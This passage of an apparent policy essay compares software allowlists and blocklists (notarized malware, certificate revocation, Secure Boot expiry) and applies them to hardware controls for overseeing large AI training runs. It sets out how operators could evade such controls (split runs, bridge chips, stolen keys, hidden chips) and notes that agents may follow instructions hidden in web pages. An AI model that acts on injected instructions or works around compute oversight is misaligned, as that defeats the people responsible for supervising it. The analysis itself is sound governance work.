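Only Apple can notarize a Mac program, so attackers cannot look for a less careful authority, but they have still got malware approved. MacRumors' *Apple's Notarization Process Repeatedly Approved Malware for Mac* (2020) reported that Apple had at least twice notarized malware disguised as an Adobe Flash installer. The malware, Shlayer, mainly filled people's Macs with ads.

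Apple revoked the developer certificates on 28 August 2020. Two days later the attackers were distributing new versions that Apple had also notarized, according to the security researcher Patrick Wardle, quoted in the blog post *Notarized Mac Malware* (2020).

Apple approves any program its scan does not recognise as malware, and Shlayer's creators changed their code often, so it is not surprising that some versions got through. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) argued that notarization was still worth having as one of several layers of protection. Every time Apple revoked a certificate, Shlayer's creators had to open a new developer account and set up their tools again. Every version they submitted gave Apple a sample of the malware and information that might identify them.

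Wardle soon reported that Shlayer's developers had stopped notarizing it and gone back to persuading people to override Gatekeeper. Notarization had evidently become too much trouble for them, but only because they had an easier way to get Shlayer to run. Apple has since made the override harder to use.

Some attackers still get their apps notarized. In April 2026 The Eclectic Light Company warned that fraudulent Mac apps are "commonly notarised" and that some had come from the App Store, where Apple's staff review each app.

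### Choosing the date of a revocation

When an authority learns that somebody has stolen a signing key, it can revoke the certificate, but the same key has usually signed good programs as well.

Certificates typically last from one to three years, but people use programs for much longer. Developers therefore attach a timestamp from an independent service, which proves that they signed the program while the certificate was valid. Windows then accepts the signature even after the certificate expires. Malware can have a timestamp too, so its signature can also outlast the certificate. To stop it, the authority that issued the certificate has to revoke it and choose a date from which its signatures no longer count.

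Suppose a developer receives a certificate in January and signs one program in March and another in September. A thief uses the key to sign malware in June, and nobody notices until November. The authority could choose any of three dates:

| Date of revocation | Program from March | Malware from June | Program from September |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Stops working | Stops working | Stops working |
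| June | Still trusted | Stops working | Stops working |
| November | Still trusted | Still trusted | Still trusted |

"Stops working" here means that the computer no longer trusts the signature, which blocks the program on a machine that requires a trusted signature. June looks like the best choice, but it is safe only if the thief did not also sign something in May that nobody has found. January is the safest date, but it does the most damage to the developer and their customers.

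The makers of Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, signed part of it with a key stolen from the chip company Realtek. The certificate authority dated its revocation of Realtek's certificate to the day they signed the worm, so programs Realtek signed later also lost their valid signatures.

### How long revocation takes

In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) followed the process from the discovery of a stolen key to the delivery of the warning. On average, an authority revoked a compromised certificate 171.4 days after malware signed with it first appeared. Industry rules allow seven days in most cases, but that period starts when somebody reports the problem, and much of the delay probably came before that. Using a method ecologists use to count wild animals, the researchers estimated that even a large antivirus company sees only about 36.5% of the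 compromised certificates.

Authorities also set the wrong revocation date for 62 certificates, which left 402 pieces of malware with valid signatures. Another 788 certificates did not include an address where a computer could check whether they had been revoked. Some authorities removed certificates from their revocation lists after they expired, although timestamped malware still relied on those certificates.

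A later and much larger study by Zhao and colleagues found that certificate authorities had revoked 17.56% of the certificates used to sign malware, compared with 24% in the 2017 study. Among the revoked certificates whose revocation date they could check, about 24% had the wrong date. More than 91,000 pieces of malware still passed Microsoft's signature check.

Some of these certificates can no longer be revoked. Windows accepts a revocation notice only if the authority has signed it, normally with the key it used to issue the certificate. That key has its own certificate, which eventually expires, and one industry standard then requires the authority to destroy the key. After that, nobody can sign a notice that Windows will accept, but the timestamped malware still looks valid. Zhao and colleagues call such certificates "ghost certificates". Of 9,725 abused certificates that nobody had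 revoked, 3,789 met the conditions for being ghost certificates. A major authority confirmed that it could not revoke one of them for this reason.

Windows can still block particular files that Microsoft knows are malware. When the researchers tested one ghost certificate, Windows blocked a file linked to a well-known hacking group, but other malware with the same signature still passed the check. Microsoft could fix this by letting Windows accept revocation notices from another source.

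### When Microsoft's 2011 certificates expired

Secure Boot has a similar problem with older software. Microsoft could block every flawed Windows bootloader from before 2023 by putting the 2011 certificate used to sign them on the blocklist. But that would also stop old installation discs and recovery drives from starting a computer. Blocking each flawed bootloader by its hash avoids this, but after BlackLotus there were too many hashes to fit in the memory on many PCs.

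The 2011 certificates began to expire in June 2026. The last of the four expired on 19 October, according to Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026). Microsoft had issued replacements in 2023 and was installing them through Windows updates.

According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, PCs that missed the replacement certificates continue to start and to install ordinary Windows updates, but cannot receive new protections for the early part of start-up, including new blocklist entries. If someone finds another flaw like the one BlackLotus used, these PCs will keep accepting the flawed bootloader.

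Some owners could not get the new certificates even if they tried:

- In July 2026 Microsoft suspended the update on some Windows 11 PCs because it was incompatible with their firmware, as Clubic's *Microsoft reconnaît un problème avec les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026) reported.
- Some PCs need new firmware from their manufacturer first. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) warns that this may be available only while the manufacturer still supports the device.
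- PCs running Windows 10 do not get the certificates unless they are in Microsoft's extended support programme, according to Notebookcheck.

Microsoft advises these owners to leave Secure Boot on because an old list still blocks a lot of malware. It could have designed PCs to stop working when the certificates expired, which would have forced everyone to update but also disabled the computers of people who had done nothing wrong. Anyone who keeps a list and wants old approvals to expire has to choose between forcing updates and letting outdated computers keep running.

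### Why an allowlist needs a blocklist

An owner with a list of 30 hashes on one computer can withdraw an approval by deleting an entry. A list keeper who approves programs by signing them cannot do this, because every copy of the program already has the signature. The keeper must instead publish a list of signatures that computers should no longer accept, which is a blocklist.

Secure Boot's blocklist, Microsoft's list of vulnerable drivers and Apple's power to revoke tickets all serve this purpose.

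These blocklists have the same weaknesses as any other blocklist. So a computer with a strict allowlist refuses unknown programs by default, but it also allows, by default, programs that somebody approved by mistake.

Some organisations that maintain a list of approved programs also use a scanner to monitor what those programs do. In August 2026, Apple updated its scanner, XProtect, to also detect malware by its behaviour on some Macs, The Eclectic Light Company reported.

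### Approved programs that run other instructions

Even a list with no mistakes does little to limit what an approved interpreter will do. A browser runs the scripts in web pages, a spreadsheet program runs macros, and a script engine runs whatever file it receives. The computer checks that the interpreter is on the list, but the instructions come from another file, which may be new.

Attackers used this against Macs in December 2025. *From ClickFix to code signed* (Xhaflaire, 2025), a report from the Mac security company Jamf, describes a fake messaging app that Apple had notarized. The app downloaded an information-stealing script and ran it with one of the Mac's own script engines. Apple's scan could not have examined the script, because it was not in the app. Apple revoked the developer's certificate after Jamf reported it.

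The usual defence is to put scripts on the allowlist as well. Many office products can do this, but the interpreter itself has to check whether a script is approved, because the operating system cannot easily distinguish an interpreter opening a script from a word processor opening a letter. Microsoft has built such a check into PowerShell, a script engine in Windows. On a PC with an enforced allowlist, PowerShell gives unapproved scripts only a limited set of commands. Microsoft's Office programs also block macros in files from the internet by default.

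Other developers have decided that listing scripts is not worth the work. Google designed Santa to ignore scripts, partly because many applications generate temporary ones that administrators could not approve in advance.

### Why iPhones restrict code made at run time

A browser can run a script by reading and carrying out each instruction, which is slow, or by translating the script into machine code as it runs, which is much faster. The second method is called just-in-time compilation.

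A phone that accepts only signed code has to make an exception for the translated code, which has no signature because it did not exist when Apple reviewed the browser. The phone has to set aside some memory where the browser can write new machine code and then run it. If an attacker finds a flaw in the browser, that memory is an obvious place to put malicious code.

Apple solved this by making an exception for its own browser engine but not for other apps. For years, every browser on the iPhone had to use Apple's engine. Since 2024, under the Digital Markets Act, Apple has let approved browser makers in the EU use their own. Apple also offers Lockdown Mode, a setting for people who may be targets of sophisticated attacks. It turns off just-in-time compilation, which slows web pages but gives attackers one less way in.

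Apps without this permission can still include an ordinary interpreter, because it never creates new machine code. Apple has approved every machine instruction the phone runs, but a script determines the order in which they run. Apple's rules therefore forbid apps from downloading scripts that change what the app is for. The phone cannot enforce this by checking signatures, so Apple has to rely on its reviewers.

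The phone's main protection against a bad script is the sandbox around each app, which limits the script to what the app itself can do. A script in a game cannot read the owner's messages unless the game can.

The web remains a large gap in Apple's allowlist, because a developer can rewrite a program as a web page, which Apple does not have to approve. After Apple removed the Hong Kong protest app HKmap.live, people could still open the same map in their browser. This gap is reassuring for people who worry about Apple's power over apps, and it would also make a program harder for a government to ban.

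### What people would lose without interpreters

A list keeper could close the gap by refusing all interpreters. Apple had a similar rule in the App Store's early years. In 2009 it rejected an app that imitated the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, because people could use the app to write programs in BASIC. Apple relaxed the rule the following year.

A complete ban on interpreters would break most websites, which need scripts to work properly. Scientists could not analyse data in Python, accountants could not use macros, and children could not learn to program on the computers they had. Many games, text editors and design tools would also stop working because they contain interpreters.

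It is also hard to say what counts as an interpreter. Since 2021, Microsoft Excel has let people define their own functions in formulas, which can now express any computation that a general-purpose programming language can. An organisation that banned macros but kept Excel would still be allowing such a language. Even a program that only displays documents follows instructions in the file about where to put each letter.

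Banning script interpreters makes sense on machines that do one job, such as ticket kiosks and factory controllers. These machines can work without an interpreter, and removing it takes away a tool that attackers often use. On an office computer, restricting what interpreters can reach is more realistic than removing them.

### Programs that run only once

AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on a computer, widen the gap. An agent that has to combine 50 spreadsheets may write a new short program for the job, run it once and delete it.

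Administrators cannot add hashes to an allowlist as fast as agents write new programs. Suppose a company has 20 agents and each writes 200 programs a day. If each program took five minutes to approve, the company would need about 42 people approving programs for eight hours a day. Most of the programs would be useless by the time someone approved them.

The company could instead have a computer sign everything the agents write, as it might for its programmers, but a signature would not show that a program was safe. An agent can make a mistake or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and the computer would sign the result. Similarly, in the Induc case, programmers signed infected programs without knowing it.

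Asking the user to approve each program is not much better. The owner in the opening example could vouch for the morning's program because they had written it, but someone who asks an agent for a finished report has not read the code and may not be able to. By the twentieth request in an hour, most people will click "yes" without looking.

A blocklist also has trouble with a program that exists in only one copy, because the program has no known hash and no reputation. A scanner that flags programs for being new would flag nearly everything an agent writes.

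The company can still control what the agent's programs do by running them in a sandbox that contains only the files for the task. Programs that combine invoices may need to read those invoices and write one report, but they do not need the network, so the sandbox can block it. A bad program could then produce a false report, but it could not send the invoices to a stranger or encrypt the rest of the company's files. Cruz preferred this approach in 2005 to a choice between full access and none.

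The sandbox becomes less useful as the agent's job grows. An agent that manages a company's servers needs permission to change them, and a harmful program with the same permission could shut them down. The company can ask for a person's approval before the few actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database. This is much less work than approving every program, and the person is more likely to understand what they are approving. If a rule is narrow, the agent could also attach a proof that its program obeys it.

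The company still needs an allowlist for the software beneath the sandbox, so that an agent's program cannot replace the sandbox. But the list no longer determines which programs run on the computer, because any program can run inside the sandbox.

The studies of signed malware cannot show how well this arrangement works. Their newest samples date from 2024, and they counted files that attackers had distributed, so they would miss a harmful program that an agent wrote and deleted on one machine. A company that adopts agents will need its own records of what they ran, including copies of the programs, to find out afterwards what went wrong.

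## What each architecture would demand of an oversight regime for computing

Suppose several countries agree that nobody may train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations (additions or multiplications) without permission from an authority they set up. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training above that size, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). If an AI chip completes 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 30,000 chips would reach the limit in about 96 days, while one chip would take nearly 8,000 years.

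The countries could require chips that refuse any work the authority has not approved, which is an allowlist. They could let chips run anything and have inspectors look for forbidden training, which is a blocklist. Or they could make it physically difficult to use thousands of chips for one model, and keep no list of programs.

### Licences for chips

The simplest allowlist approves chips instead of programs. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licensing scheme that works like this:

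1. The authority writes a licence that names one chip and states how much work it may do, then signs the licence with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, which its maker has stored in memory that nobody can alter.
3. The chip rejects licences meant for other chips and licences it has already used.
4. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles.
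5. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying licences. The research organisation RAND has described a version of this for AI chips in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal speed, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that speed, the 96-day training run would take about 26 years. The chip wouldn't need an internet connection, because someone could deliver the licence on a drive.

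Licences would make stolen and smuggled chips much less useful, since thieves and smugglers could not renew the licences. But an operator with 30,000 licensed chips could still use them all for a forbidden training run. The authority could refuse to renew licences unless the operator reported what the chips were doing, but it would need a way to check the reports.

### Off-switches inside the chip

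If a single circuit checks the licence, an attacker has to defeat only that circuit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of "security blocks" into each chip. Each block controls something simple but essential, such as which way data travels, and stops working without a valid licence.

Every block has an allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on, and each operation uses some of it up. To get more, the block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority. The authority signs a licence that works only for that number, so the owner can't reuse the licence. The main design stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits right next to them.

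Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this estimate tight, because makers of bank cards have found that protection against physical attacks takes up a lot of space.

In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. The authority would have to issue 2 billion licences a day, so a machine would sign them. A licence would show that the authority still trusted the chip's owner, but nobody would have looked at the program.

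The signing key would be an obvious target, because anyone who stole it could unlock every chip and anyone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable them all. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. Licences could last for days, so that a broken network connection would not immediately stop a data centre.

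### Approving programs

To enforce the rule on training, the authority has to control what licensed chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists several ways to do this and estimates how feasible each would be against a determined government.

Under workload approval, a chip runs a job only if the authority has signed it. Scher and Thiergart rate its feasibility as medium and expect it to take two to five years to develop. They give the same rating to "software and firmware restrictions", which limit chips to approved functions. For example, the restrictions might prevent a chip from taking part in training that uses more than 16 chips, or allow it to train only models that an international authority has approved. Scher and Thiergart write that the choice between an "allow list" and a "disallow list" here "likely affects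 feasibility".

Scher and Thiergart's separate entries for the two lists suggest why. With an allowlist, the authority would issue the code itself and certify specific jobs, such as answering questions with a particular model on a particular server. They also rate this as medium, with a development time of two to five years. A blocklist would stop chips from performing backpropagation, the backward pass in training. They rate this as low, with a development time of two to 15 years, and add that it "may be impossible".

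Backpropagation uses much the same mathematics as permitted work, so a chip cannot easily recognise it. Scher and Thiergart think that to block it, the authority would probably have to replace existing AI software with approved libraries and stop developers from writing code outside them. That would effectively be an allowlist. The ratings are rough judgements from 2024, but scanners on other computers fail because of the same difficulty in telling forbidden code from permitted code.

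Whichever list it uses, the authority needs rollback protection, which stops a chip from returning to older firmware after an update. Without it, an operator could avoid a new rule by reinstalling the previous version, much as miners kept using Nvidia's faulty driver. Nvidia's H100 appears to have rollback protection, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure enough to resist a government.

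### A second processor to enforce the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could read them, count operations, check licences for large jobs and block instructions that break the rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate system would wipe the secret keys and could destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

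The guarantee processor could block the chip unless the operator installed new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. The authority could use these updates to change the rules or repair security flaws. The operator would therefore have to keep accepting rules written after it bought the chip.

The design also offers some privacy. Guarantee processors on thousands of chips could combine their counts and produce a signed statement that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, without revealing the exact number or the code. All sides would have to trust the processor, so Petrie and colleagues want its design to be public and its manufacture closely monitored.

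They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if a second processor had to handle all its input and output.

### Who signs, and what they have to read

A national regulator could sign approvals for companies in its own country. For rival governments, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a large training run could require approval from several states. If any one state could veto a run, it could hold up a competitor's research. If a majority could decide, it might block the minority's data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that nobody has built a prototype of joint approval or worked out what should happen when a government doesn't reply.

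The authority would also have to know more than the size of each job, because an operator could split one large training run into several small ones, each starting from the model the last one produced. Scher and Thiergart suggest requiring a new model to start from random numbers that the authority can reproduce, which would prove that no earlier training went into it. But developers often have good reason to keep training an existing model. For those jobs, the authority would need a record of the model's history and would have to add up the operations from every stage.

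To confirm that a job described as answering questions was not training a model, the authority would have to read the job's code or trust a guarantee processor to check it. AI companies guard their code and models closely, and governments may regard them as military secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking sensitive material in a data centre that both sides trust, or employing inspectors who live on site and have little contact with home. Either arrangement would take a long time to negotiate.

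### Research that changes every hour

AI researchers change their programs constantly. Suppose a company has 500 researchers who each start ten new or altered jobs a day. If the authority took an hour to review each job, it would need 625 reviewers working eight-hour days for that company alone.

An oversight regime could exempt small jobs from needing permission. Under the 16-chip limit, a group of chips running for a year would complete about 2 × 10^23 operations, one five-hundredth of the amount that needs permission. Researchers could run most of their experiments on such groups without permission. Petrie and colleagues also discuss a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small users, and a category of "irrevocably allowed" workloads.

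Only a few organisations do training runs near the limit, so the authority could review those individually. But it could not restrict a run to a fixed set of approved files, because engineers repair faults and adjust settings during a run that lasts months. It would have to approve a model and a budget of operations, and let the engineers change the code within that budget. This would be enough to enforce a rule about size, but not one about what the model learns.

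Large services that use finished models would be harder to accommodate. If the authority issues the code, a company that finds a way to answer questions with 20% less computation would have to wait for approval before using it. Scientists who run weather or protein simulations on thousands of chips of the same kind would also need approval, although they are not training AI models.

### Chips already sold

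These controls would not affect existing chips unless somebody modified them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that new designs would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, an allowlist would not cover most chips until between 2032 and the end of 2034. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are meanwhile producing more and more chips without such controls.

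Scher and Thiergart think firmware updates could add licences to some current chips within one to three years. They doubt that the licences would stop a government, so inspectors would also need cameras or seals to detect tampering. One kind of guarantee processor might take less than two years to design and test, after which technicians could attach it to existing chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) weighs the security of options ranging from new software to custom hardware against how soon each could be ready.

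Operators would have to agree to the modifications and declare all their chips, so for years an allowlist regime would also need much of what a blocklist requires.

### A complete register of chips

Under a blocklist, the chips themselves would be left unrestricted, and inspectors would look for forbidden training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into checking that an operator's declared uses are real and lawful, and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known data centres or on hidden chips.

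They therefore need a register of every AI chip, its owner and its location. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record new ones as they leave the factory. Finding those already sold is harder. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that US authorities broke up after it moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough to complete 10^26 operations in a year and a half.

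A chip could help prove where it is by answering signed messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. The main danger is that someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from somewhere else.

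The United States may soon require something like this for exports. The Chip Security Act would give the government a year to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted them. Location signals, company declarations and on-site audits could all qualify. The US chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to an interview reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

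The act is one of three chip-export bills that Congress has considered adding to its annual defence bill. The last lawmaker whose agreement was needed approved the addition of all three on 3 December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Even if the act passes, it will record where chips are but not what they compute. It also covers only exports, while about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters is in the United States, according to figures Gomes cites.

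### Accounting for every chip-hour

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out how operators use them. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The inspectors, not the operators, would have to control these devices. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that there were a few million high-performance AI chips, and that manufacturing enough sensors could take many months to a couple of years.

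The inspectors can then do compute accounting. They subtract the work they have verified from what the chips could have done, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden run. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. The table assumes that the inspectors can account for 95% of the available time in a 30-day month.

| Chips | Unexplained chip-hours a month | Time to hide a run of 10^26 operations |
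|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 360,000 | 16 years |
| 100,000 | 3.6 million | 19 months |
| 1 million | 36 million | 2 months |

The same 5% gap is harmless at a small site but large enough to hide a forbidden run in a country with a million chips. Inspectors may also struggle to reduce it, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a training run that officially takes 10^25 operations actually uses 1.5 times as many.

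Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating short pieces of it and comparing the results. They would need the code, the data and saved copies of the model, much the same secrets an authority would see under an allowlist. A blocklist therefore requires less access than an allowlist only while the readings raise no suspicion.

### Inspectors and alarms

Inspectors would also visit data centres to count chips and look for tampering. These visits could begin immediately because they need no new technology. Random visits would be better than scheduled ones. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the act for allowing "periodic" audits, since an operator who knows the date can move evidence before the inspectors arrive.

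Baker and colleagues add whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. A secret training run on 30,000 chips would involve many people, any of whom might report it. Such reports are harder to count on in a country that punishes whistleblowers, or where the staff believe the project protects them.

When an alarm goes off, somebody has to decide whether it is genuine. The treaty would have to specify how soon inspectors could enter and what they could see, and it should also specify what happens if the operator refuses them entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusal could itself count as a violation, as it can in nuclear agreements. Otherwise, an operator could keep inspectors out until the training was finished.

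A blocklist for AI training would give inspectors more time to respond than antivirus companies have. Malware can steal a password in a second, but one day into a 96-day training run, a model has had only about 1% of its training. Inspectors who react within a few days can therefore prevent most of the training. They would also need to secure the unfinished model, or the operator could copy it and continue somewhere else.

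### Making large-scale training slow

The countries could limit how quickly groups of chips exchange data, rather than judge programs. Training a large model on thousands of chips requires the chips to share a huge number of updates. Answering a question takes far fewer chips, and each group only needs to receive and send text.

Scher and Thiergart worked out an example using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained it mostly in groups of 128 chips. Each group had to send and receive about 810 gigabytes of updates roughly every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A group of the same size answering questions needs about 85 kilobytes a second, so training takes about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

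Researchers have learned to exchange updates less often and to compress them. Scher and Thiergart assume that each method could reduce the traffic by a factor of 100, to 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which leaves enough capacity for text but would still slow training that uses these methods by a factor of about 100.

At that speed, loading Llama into a group's memory would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow an occasional fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator might try to use these connections to exchange training updates, but each group would process about 28,000 batches of text between them. They cite an experiment on a much smaller model in which results suffered even when groups exchanged updates every 500 batches.

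Scher and Thiergart think a bandwidth limit could be ready within two years using ordinary network equipment, with inspectors and cameras to check for hidden cables. Building the limit into the chips would take three to five years. Inspectors would not have to read code, but services that produce video might need more bandwidth than the limit allows. If the limit is built into a fixed group of chips, technicians would need a secure way to replace the ones that fail.

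O'Gara and colleagues describe a way around the limit. An operator who managed to alter a few chips could use them as bridges between groups, which would be much cheaper than altering every chip.

### Slowing a chip on command

Another possibility is to slow the chip itself only when necessary. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 with controls that restrict its memory. Cutting one part of the memory to an eighth of its size made the chip up to 80% slower at reading prompts. Delaying access to the same memory had a similar effect on writing answers. The controls would add few circuits, and the chip would settle at its new speed in less than a thousandth of a second.

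Throttling is milder than a complete shutdown, so it is a more suitable response to an alarm that may be false. But an 80% reduction only stretches a 96-day run to 480 days, and an operator with five times as many chips could still finish on time. Ma and Forzani tested the use of finished models, not training, and they leave others to decide when to slow a chip and who may give the order. Throttling also needs some of the same security as an off-switch, because the operator must not be able to block that order.

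### The three approaches compared

| | Allowlist | Blocklist | Limits on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone has to define | Approved jobs and models, and the size below which no approval is needed | Signs of forbidden training, and how much unexplained computing to tolerate | The size of a group of chips and its outside bandwidth, or a chip's maximum speed |
| Who sees what | The authority sees code and models, unless a trusted processor checks them | Inspectors see locations, power use and network traffic, and code when they check a job | Inspectors see cables and network equipment, but no code |
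| New hardware | New chips or secure add-on processors | Sensors or network taps, and a trusted data centre for checking work | Slower network links, or new chips if the limit is built in |
| How it fails | An operator breaks the lock or steals a key, or uses chips that have no lock | An operator hides chips or disguises training | Training comes to need less communication, or altered chips connect the groups |
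| Effect on lawful users | Delays, and the risk that the authority switches off their chips | Monitoring, inspections and false alarms | Slow loading, and poor performance on some large jobs |

Bandwidth limits look like the best place to start for a rule that concerns only the size of a training run. They could be ready sooner than a secure allowlist, and nobody would have to decide which programs are acceptable. They would also need a register of chips and regular inspections, because they don't restrict chips outside the regime.

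### When training needs less computation

Every year, developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose the amount needed for a dangerous model halves each year and the authority lowers its limit to match. After three years, training such a model in 96 days would take 3,750 chips instead of the 30,000 it takes now. After ten years, it would take about 29.

An authority with an allowlist can lower the limit through a firmware update, but it will have to review many more applications. After nine years, the exemption for groups of 16 chips would no longer be safe, because one group could reach the new limit within a year. Under a blocklist, inspectors would have to account for computing time more and more precisely. The bandwidth limit would fail after about six years, when a single group of 128 chips could complete a forbidden run in a year without exchanging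 updates with other groups.

The halving rate is only an illustration, but any steady improvement eventually leads to the same result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a critic, Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can also improve a finished model with less than 1% of its training computation, or by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a limit on training runs would miss both methods.

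### When training spreads out

The regime also becomes harder to enforce if developers can train one model at many small sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Llama 3.1 405B is 40 times as large, so this does not yet prove that developers can train the most advanced models this way. The same paper describes warnings that the usefulness of network limits is "increasingly questionable", but Scher and Thiergart expect the limits to remain useful if the authority keeps adjusting them.

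Training might also come to depend on text that other models generate. Groups of chips could generate this text separately, within their bandwidth limits, leaving only a small amount of training for the end.

O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to affect licences and location checks less, because these apply to each chip wherever it is. Forbidden runs would be harder for an inspector to find, because each site might have too few chips to attract attention, and a developer could rent the chips from several cloud companies that do not share their records. The register would have to include small data centres that inspectors could otherwise have ignored.

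### Who holds the switch

The strongest political objection is to giving anyone the power to turn off another country's computers. A few countries design and make the most advanced chips, so they would be best placed to control the keys. Nuclear inspectors cannot shut down a reactor from abroad, and governments that depend on imported chips are unlikely to give anyone that power over their data centres. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would make abuse less likely, but could stop them from acting in an emergency.

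A government could also use an approval system against critics, or to protect established companies from new competitors. This risk depends more on who keeps the list than on the engineering. Apple, for example, has removed apps under political pressure. Baker and colleagues would limit oversight to computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement. These limits are sensible, but a later government could loosen them once the hardware was in place.

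Strict control could also drive people away from the regime. A country that fears being switched off has a good reason to make its own chips without locks, and China is already investing heavily in chipmaking. Gomes argues that when governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and models they can run privately. He favours hardware controls, but wants them used to make models safer to share rather than to restrict access to them.

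### When ordinary computers are enough

Advanced AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues. These proposals could therefore leave phones, laptops and games consoles alone. Mueller, a sceptic whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also quotes, thinks this separation will not last, because AI is "just distributed computing" and governing it would mean controlling all such computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

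Mueller's argument is weak if a training run needs 30,000 specialised chips, but much stronger if a few dozen ordinary graphics cards can do the same work. Gomes notes that people already run capable models on home computers, although running a model takes far less computation than training one.

An allowlist would have to cover every PC that could join an AI training run. Owners would need permission to run their own programs and would lose most programming-language interpreters. A blocklist would need a compulsory scanner on every PC, and an allowlist of low-level software to protect the scanner. Slower graphics cards would make the scanner unnecessary, but they would also impair games and much scientific work. Petrie and colleagues accept that their guarantee processors could govern only the most advanced AI.
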